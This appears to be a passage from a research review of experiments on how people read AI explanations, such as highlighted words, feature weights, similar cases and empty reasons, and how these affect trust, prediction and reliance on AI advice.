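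The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so a word's shade was unrelated to its length or meaning. No shade has a correct rating, but if people read only the colour, nothing else about the word should help predict their ratings. The researchers tested this by fitting a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect on how important people rated a word. At the same shade, people rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured box. They gave lower ratings in longer sentences and higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Ratings also rose gradually over the session. A word's rating also depended on how its shade ranked within the sentence, which suggests that people compared the shades instead of reading each one on a fixed scale.

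Some participants' comments show how this happened. One gave only a 3 to a red full stop because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Another gave a 1 to a surname in a very pale shade because they thought the system probably hadn't noticed it.

These distortions are small compared with the effect of colour. The statistical model assumes that a continuous scale underlies the 7-point ratings. On that scale, the curve for colour spans ten units or more, while the curve for word length spans about one at most. A reader is unlikely to mistake a pale long word for a dark short one, but could easily rank two words of similar shade in the wrong order.

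Some of this may not count as misreading. The person who marked down the full stop saw that it was red but didn't believe the colour, which was sensible because the colours were random. This defence works for punctuation and emotional words but hardly for word length, since few people would argue that a model gives more weight to eight-letter words.

### Neighbouring words

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used the same procedure to test whether the shade of one word changes how important the next one seems, such as whether the colour of "New" affects the rating of "York" in "New York". Participants read 150 Wikipedia sentences and believed that a model was deciding whether each one stated a fact. In one experiment 64 people saw random shades, and in another 36 people saw real SHAP scores from a language model.

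When words were shaded at random, the rated importance of a word moved towards the shade level of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, so a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important. This happened only when the rated word had a medium shade. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a strongly coloured one made the word seem less important.

With SHAP scores, both effects came from the word on the right within the same phrase. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, while the random shades did not. Neighbouring words therefore seem to matter, though it isn't clear which neighbour will matter in a given display. For words in the same phrase, the fitted effect spanned about one unit with random shades and two and a half with SHAP scores.

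The experiment also served as a replication. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on ratings in the three studies by Schuff and colleagues and in the random-shade experiment by Jacovi and colleagues. Schuff and colleagues ran their second study in German with 25 people. Their third study had 60 people and used scores from Integrated Gradients.

| Property | English, random | German, random | English, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random |
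|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Point in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the shade in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No |

Only word length had an effect every time. In the German study, writing a word entirely in capitals had a potentially large effect of 1.9 units, but the standard error was nearly 1.

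### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to make the display easier to read correctly. The first uses the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people will overrate or underrate, then makes the overrated words paler and the underrated ones darker. By the model's predictions, this removed 84% to 100% of the distortion in three example sentences. When people rated the corrected sentences, the drift over the session disappeared, but word length still distorted their ratings as strongly as before, in a different way.

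The second method replaces the colours with a bar chart. Every word gets a bar of the same width, and the top and bottom of the chart mark the highest and lowest possible scores. The bars eliminated the effect of word length. People still compared words within a sentence, although the researchers had expected the fixed scale to prevent this. Neither method removed most of the other distortions.

However, users may not want bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts classify 200 research articles each, with attention weights shown as background colour, as the darkness of the text or as a bar under each word. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. They also found bars more frustrating. This is weak evidence because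 there were only five participants, and the helpfulness ratings don't show that the experts read the colours more accurately. None of the formats impressed them much, but they rated a plain display of the model's confidence above 4 out of 5.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who reads a highlight correctly may still not understand the model. Understanding can mean feeling that the model makes sense, being able to predict its output, or being able to tell when it is wrong. Questionnaires usually measure the feeling. Prediction has two standard tests, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes both for large language models. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input.

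In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 students and five kinds of explanation. One small neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's output and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the output on the same new cases again. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't do well only by working out the right answer.

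Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income table, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Explanations that showed the most similar case from a set of typical ones improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. The 11.3-point and 9.5-point gains were the only significant results in 20 comparisons, of which about one would be expected by chance. Students also saw the examples or cases again before making their second predictions, so practice may account for some of the gains.

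A list of important words can be of little help, as one film review shows. The model judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events" to be positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" made the output negative. LIME's explanation included all three original words but gave them tiny weights, so nothing in it suggested that changing them would matter. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 predictions about this case were right.

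The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. These ratings did not predict the students' accuracy. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating (4.78 out of 7) and raised accuracy by 1 point. On the income table, a combination of several methods had the second-highest rating (5.10) and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction.

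Recent studies apply the same test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and explicitly told them not to give their own. That instruction addresses the habit Schuff and colleagues observed of people substituting their own opinion for the model's.

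*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models in place of people, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. These models tried to predict how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts, and did no better with the Qwen models' explanations than without them. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. People might respond differently, but the original explanations probably contained little that a person could use, since even strong models gained nothing from them.

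### Spotting a model's mistakes

Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether people saw the weight of each feature or only the predicted price. The predictions were the same across versions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

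In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly best at guessing its predictions. Yet they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. They did rate their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

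The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the national average, had the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. This time, those who saw the weights corrected the model's error about as much as everyone else. The researchers suggested two reasons for the earlier result. People who see many numbers may not notice that the apartment is odd, and people who have just guessed the model's high price may stay close to it.

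A fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the price less, so the guess can't be the whole cause. Some participants also saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This supports the idea that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. But the warning also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account, which people without the warning had to think of themselves.

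The experiments did not test highlighted words, which may be less distracting than a column of weights. They did show that an explanation can make people less likely to correct an error even when it contains the error's exact cause.

### Reasons with no content

If people respond to an explanation without using its content, an empty explanation should work nearly as well as an informative one. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the only reason was needing to make copies, which added no information.

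*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared real and empty explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones that described the calculation and how certain the system was, and a third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

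Two of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of 10 with empty explanations and all 10 with real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With only 10 people per group, a split of 0 and 4 would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

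A larger experiment only partly supports this. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice case, one group read a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read only that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run, and a third saw no explanation. All three groups then took a test without help.

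The group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. But people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people with none, so simply giving a reason did not have the effect it had in the photocopier study.

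Some explanations lower trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with highlighted image regions. When the highlights made little sense to humans, participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised trust. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, random explanations lowered trust, while faithful ones made no significant difference.

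People may be reacting to whether an explanation seems sensible, which would reconcile these results. The diet app's sentences sounded sensible even though they were empty, whereas a heatmap on the wrong part of a picture doesn't look sensible. One study doesn't fit this account. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won, and fewer people followed the AI than when there were no explanations. Many people have their own opinions about Eurovision songs, which may have made them harder to sway.

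### What ratings of clarity measure

This is a problem for studies that judge an explanation by asking users how clear or helpful it is. High ratings may reflect how sensible the explanation sounds, or how well users think they have done. Shymanski and colleagues found that people who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 between error and rating), but ratings did not differ significantly between useful and empty explanations.

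*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that 213 people trusted a system more when it gave an explanation, with no measurable difference between visual, rule-based and written versions. Scores for how understandable and predictable the system seemed did not show the same increase. The experiment had no group that saw empty explanations, so it can't show whether the content of the explanations contributed to the increase in trust.

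Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend using empty explanations as a baseline. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) made a similar comparison with explanations written by a language model. Participants judged how large a prediction model's error was, with SHAP scores always visible. Their accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one written for a different case. These differences were well within chance. Confidence rose with the right explanation and, less certainly, with the one for a different case (p = 0.051).

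Studies still commonly ask people to rate explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two ways of explaining the decisions of a classifier that detects fake reviews, highlighted words and explanations written by a language model. The language model based its explanations on cues that interviewees said they looked for, such as personal detail and a coherent story. Participants rated the written explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive. These ratings don't show whether the written explanations helped people notice when the classifier was wrong.

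## What highlights do to decisions with a known answer

Many early experiments reported that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its suggestions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and found that the AI alone would have done better in every case. In one test with deceptive hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people working alone, anything that makes them follow it more often raises their score, even if it doesn't help them spot its mistakes.

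### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which blind agreement would gain people little. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test. The AI was RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained separately for each task. They chose reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, close to people's pilot scores of 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. On the law-school questions, the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

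About 100 crowdworkers took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage. The other groups also saw an explanation. In the simplest version, LIME highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. A second version also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer, in another colour. An adaptive version used both colours when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%, and one colour otherwise. No program could produce reasonable explanations for the law-school questions, so one researcher prepared short arguments for the answer options, partly from a test-preparation book.

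Everyone saw the AI's suggestion straight away and learned after each item whether their own answer was right. People who scored above 90% on the reviews earned a bonus. The AI was right 84% of the time, so they could not earn the bonus just by copying it.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone. With highlights for the AI's answer they scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89% (p = 0.24). On the other two tasks, too, people with any kind of AI help outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but no explanation improved on the confidence score. The benefit varied widely by task. With the confidence score alone, accuracy rose by 20.1% relative to unassisted people on the law-school questions and by only 2.2% on book reviews.

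People who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but they did worse on beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall scores. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would offset a loss of about five points on the other 8.

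Book reviews were the exception, because there highlights for the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% over the confidence score when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were ones that people working alone rarely made, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw it fail on easy cases and learned to rely on it less. Participants' own accounts partly support this. In the sample the researchers analysed, 30% of people with book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions. One person stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers.

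This can't be the whole explanation, though. People shown only the confidence score saw the AI make the same mistakes and got the same feedback, yet they did worse. Perhaps highlights make an easy mistake even more obvious by showing the reader that the AI relied on the wrong sentence, but the experiment did not test this.

### Persuasion and selective reading

One proposed cause of the extra errors is that explaining only the AI's answer persuades people to accept it. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who heard an explanation agreed with it more, even when it was wrong. Their pilot with 50 beer reviews supports this idea. People agreed with wrong suggestions more often when the display highlighted words for the AI's answer, and the effect was weaker when it also highlighted words for the opposite answer.

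The other cause is that highlights may lead people to skip text. For one book review, the AI wrongly predicted a positive verdict with 62.7% confidence. Highlighting only the evidence for this answer would have marked a favourable sentence near the start and left the negative ending unmarked, so a hurried reader could easily have stopped too soon. Of the participants who said they had used the explanations, 27% with beer reviews and 32% with book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Only 17% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. On the law-school questions, where an argument takes more work to check, the figure was 2%.

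The adaptive version was meant to counter both problems by presenting the case for the other answer when the AI was unsure. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews fell in the low-confidence half, so that case appeared for most of the mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that 18 of the 25 low-confidence suggestions were correct, so someone who became more doubtful about all 25 would have rejected more good suggestions than bad ones.

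Accuracy also did not change significantly when a researcher replaced LIME's choices with the most convincing phrases, picked by hand, although more people called these explanations useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews). This fits the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, in which people's main problem on the law-school task was following the AI in the wrong cases, because a more convincing explanation does little to help with that.

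### Feature weights and similar cases

Highlights and feature weights show what the model used, while another kind of explanation shows similar cases from the training data. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The AI was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

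Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's help. For eight cases, they saw LIME scores, shown as bars in the income task and as coloured words in the biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%).

| Accuracy | No AI | AI with feature scores | AI with similar cases |
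|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Only the similar cases produced complementary performance. People made better decisions with either kind of explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people with feature scores did about 24 percentage points worse on biographies than they had alone, and 23 points worse on income, although the income result was less certain (p = 0.09). People with similar cases did not do measurably worse. Each task had only 13 people, and Chen and colleagues advise readers to look at the trends more than the p-values.

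In the recordings, people came to override the AI in three ways. Some had a strong view of the answer from the start. One participant, who knew that truck drivers earn good money, said they would ignore the AI. Others looked at the explanation and disagreed with how much weight a feature had. Still others noticed signs that the prediction was unreliable.

Feature scores interfered with the first of these routes. One person said the text highlights made them "think less", even when the marked words were uninformative. Another described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more. When people saw feature scores, they also said more often that they had no strong view, and then tended to defer to the AI. This matches the selective reading in the review experiment, and these people had already answered some of the same cases correctly on their own. When the AI contradicted a correct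 first answer, people who saw highlighted biographies kept their answer in 7 of 17 cases, compared with 15 of 20 for people who were shown similar biographies.

Similar cases made the third route much easier. If the AI had got both similar cases wrong, people could see at once that it might be wrong again. In this experiment, that warning appeared only when the AI's current prediction was wrong. It appeared in 23 cases across the two tasks, and people gave the right answer in 20 of them. In the 33 cases where the AI was wrong but had got both similar cases right, people gave the right answer only 9 times.

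This suggests that people benefited mainly from seeing a record of the AI's past mistakes. Such a record contains the true answers to other cases, which feature scores do not, so the two differed in the amount of information as well as the format. Still, participants couldn't simply copy the answers, because someone who used the true answer of the most similar case would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on biographies.

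### Similar cases without their answers

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reported a less favourable result for examples. 274 people identified the species of birds in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was right on 7. They answered alone first, then saw the AI's suggestion. The example-based explanation was two similar photographs from the training data. The researchers left off the species names and the AI's predictions for those photographs so that the examples would not contain more information than the feature scores.

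| Explanation | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature scores | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Similar photographs with feature scores | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

With photographs, RAIR was higher and RSR lower. Final accuracy was highest without explanations, though the differences were small. The missing labels probably explain much of the conflict with the income and biography experiment. A labelled example can show that the AI got a similar case wrong. An unlabelled photograph of a similar bird only provides some support for the suggestion, which is persuasive even when the suggestion is wrong.

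In the second part of the experiment, participants had to guess what the AI would predict for new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it predicted, people who saw examples guessed its prediction correctly 33.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only feature scores. Yet in the first part, people who saw examples were more likely to go along with the AI's errors.

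A third option is a counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the input, such as a smaller loan, that would have led to a different prediction. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment that included this option. In it, 288 people each decided whether to approve eight loan applications. Participants worked without AI, with its prediction alone, or with one of four explanations: feature scores, similar cases, rules or counterfactuals. Those with AI saw its advice from the start, along with its confidence and a stated accuracy of 83%, but its accuracy on the eight applications was 63%.

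Feature scores did not significantly improve accuracy over the other conditions, and no form of AI help did significantly better than another in direct comparisons. But the odds that people followed the AI were more than three times as high when its stated confidence was high as when it was low.

A follow-up analysis was more favourable to counterfactuals. Cau and Spano found that people who saw them were more accurate, though there was almost no benefit when the AI was right. Taken at face value, this means people rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones, which a good explanation should help them do. But each group had only 48 people, each person saw only three wrong predictions, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature scores. If a larger experiment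 confirms the result, it would be another case where the explanation people find clearest isn't the one that helps them most.

### When the highlighted words look unfair

A highlight can also give people a reason to distrust the AI. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. The researchers trained two simple classifiers, one that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another that used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". Participants saw only biographies on which both classifiers gave the same answer, so two groups got identical advice with different words highlighted, and a third got the advice without highlights.

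The AI's mistakes followed stereotypes. It labeled some female professors as teachers and some male teachers as professors. The main results cover twelve biographies, and the AI was right about half of them.

| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 50.0% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Correct suggestions overridden | 31.0% | 32.0% | 35.6% |

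Without highlights, people overrode wrong suggestions more often than correct ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Neither kind of highlight improved that ability. When the highlights marked gendered words, people overrode more suggestions, both correct and wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Participants who saw highlights also rated the fairness of the AI's procedure from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 among those who saw job-related words highlighted and 2.54 among those who saw gendered words. People who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the suggestions, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. The researchers examined this most closely in the gendered-word group. As ratings fell there, useful and harmful overrides increased at about the same rate, so people who rated the AI as less fair rejected more of its advice but were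 no better at choosing what to reject.

The highlights still changed how errors were split between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, about half through fewer errors about women (36.6%) and half through more errors about men (26.9%). Job-related highlights widened the gap to 24.1 points, because errors about men fell to 17.0% while errors about women hardly changed.

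The job-related highlights accurately described a model that never used the most obvious gendered words, and people considered that model fairer. But it made the same stereotyped mistakes as the other model, so someone who checks highlights for offensive words may be reassured by a system whose errors are just as uneven. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such highlights do not reliably make decisions fairer.

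### The right comparison

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's prediction by testing three conditions: no AI, a prediction alone, and a prediction with an explanation. Three hundred people judged either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether someone had a high income. The explanations were anchors, short rules that list a few features that are enough to determine the prediction whatever the other features are.

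On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, its predictions made people more accurate. Adding rules to explain the predictions made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, people scored 63.7% alone, and neither predictions alone nor predictions with explanations improved on that. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations did not measurably strengthen this tendency. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help outscored their AI, ten with predictions alone and four with explanations.

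Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the prediction-only group, they could have concluded that explained AI improves decisions. The think-aloud experiment by Chen and colleagues has the same problem because it compared explained predictions with no AI at all. Some of the overreliance seen with feature scores may therefore have come from the predictions themselves. The difference between feature scores and similar cases is more reliable evidence, because both came with the AI's predictions.

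The accuracy of the AI in the test also matters. Suppose an explanation makes people accept five percentage points more of all suggestions, right or wrong, in a task with two options. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by four points because most of the extra suggestions people accept are right. In both cases, people are no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. To study overreliance, researchers often include extra cases where the AI is wrong. This makes an explanation that only persuades look less useful than it would in practice. Tests with a very accurate AI have the opposite bias.

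Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support the main finding. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with explained AI advice than on their own, but that adding explanations to the advice had no detectable effect on performance. Schoeffer and colleagues also note that in most of the individual experiments, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

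*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations did well when people alone were better than the AI alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved the kind of language model people use now.

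Explanations may help when the AI's suggestion is correct and hurt when it is wrong, as they did with beer reviews, so a pooled effect near zero doesn't mean that they have no influence.

### Language models as stand-in participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, which is partly why so many have been small. Two 2026 studies tested whether language models could replace the participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, versions of five earlier human experiments. One was the income task from the think-aloud study.

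They asked only whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people's scores did, from most to least helpful, and did not expect the scores themselves to match. A model with inaccurate scores can still rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the human scores do. It should therefore be able to identify a large difference between explanations, but may reverse a small one. On the income task, people scored 71.1% with similar cases, so a model has a fair chance of ranking those first. The scores without AI and with feature scores were half a point apart, and their order could easily have been different with another 13 people.

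All the models tended to agree with the human order across the five experiments, and the OpenAI and Qwen models agreed best. The detailed results were more mixed. In an experiment where healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models agreed at least partly with the human order, but only five agreed clearly enough to rule out chance variation in their answers. With three conditions, half of the possible orders correlate positively with the correct one, so partial agreement isn't strong evidence.

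Kenny and colleagues gave the models feature scores as numbers in text, not as highlights. A model that reads a list of numbers won't be distracted by a large coloured box or skip an unmarked sentence, as a person reading highlighted text might. Simulated participants might help researchers discard an uninformative explanation early on, but they can't show how people would read the display. The researchers recommend them as a complement to human tests.

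Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared the models' actual rates of reliance with people's. They used an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions covered five subjects, and the answers began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty. Depending on the subject, people relied on strongly worded answers 83% to 90% of the time and on weakly worded ones 6% to 15% of the time.

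Some models behaved nothing like this. The smallest, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, always looked the answer up. Phi-3.5-mini relied on weakly worded answers 66% to 93% of the time. Wang and Hu then tested larger models more carefully, reading off the probability of each choice and swapping the order of the options. The best of these, Mistral Small, still differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, compared with 27.2 points for using the overall human average for every condition.

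The models were also poor at predicting how reliance changes from one subject to another. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject makes no difference. Repeating the experiment with another 50 people would give an expected error of about 3.5. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters ranked the 15 conditions much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points. A ranking may be enough to choose which displays to test on people first, but not to estimate how many wrong suggestions people would accept. The tested models were open ones from 2024, and newer models may be more accurate.

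## When users check an explanation and when they skip it

Most of the explanations in these experiments did little to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is right.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a user sees only an AI's answer that there is a way through, the user has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws its path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to computer science problems that take extremely long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

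Highlights in a film review don't save the user work. In Fok and Weld's example, as in the book review in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the highlights mark early praise but not the negative ending. The user has to read the whole review to find that ending, as they would without highlights.

Highlighting can still help users verify answers to other questions. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights the words "born in Ulm" in a source the user trusts, the user can confirm the answer by reading them. Partial verification can also help. A line that covers 90% of the route through a maze would still save the user most of the search. But if the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit is little help, because the user still has to find the way to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help,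 though they did not test this.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and those three also produced it when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but they sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, which may have helped for other reasons.

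### Help without verification

Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can instead reveal faulty reasoning by the AI, but they think this rarely helps. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. But an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review. It can also give a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, which the doctor may then reject. Even a doctor who avoids that mistake has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

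Chen and colleagues' results with similar cases are harder to reconcile with the theory. People can't verify the AI's answer about one person's income by looking at another's, yet showing them similar cases produced complementary performance, apparently because they could see where the AI had failed before. Fok and Weld's claim holds only if "verify" includes evidence about how reliable the AI is on similar cases.

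If the AI is usually right, explanations can also raise accuracy by persuading people to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of correct suggestions that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't help them override wrong ones. Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance, and they don't deny such gains. They limit the claim to single decisions, and expect explanations to be more useful for finding faults in a model or learning from it.

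Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to call reliance appropriate when the AI was more likely than the person to be right, regardless of the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

### Five experiments with mazes

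An explanation that lets people check an AI's answer is useful only if they make the effort to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort and benefit of engaging with the task, by solving it themselves or checking the AI's answer, against those of accepting the suggestion. An explanation should then reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the task, and do little if the two take similar effort.

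They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path ran through a wall.

The first experiment (340 people) used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the AI's chosen exit, and the others also saw its path highlighted. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path made no measurable difference in easy mazes or, contrary to the researchers' prediction, in medium ones. In hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

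The second experiment made the explanation harder to use by giving 170 new participants written directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted paths. In medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than the 170 participants who had seen highlighted paths in the first experiment. They did about as badly as people with no explanation, so merely having an explanation did not seem to make them more trusting.

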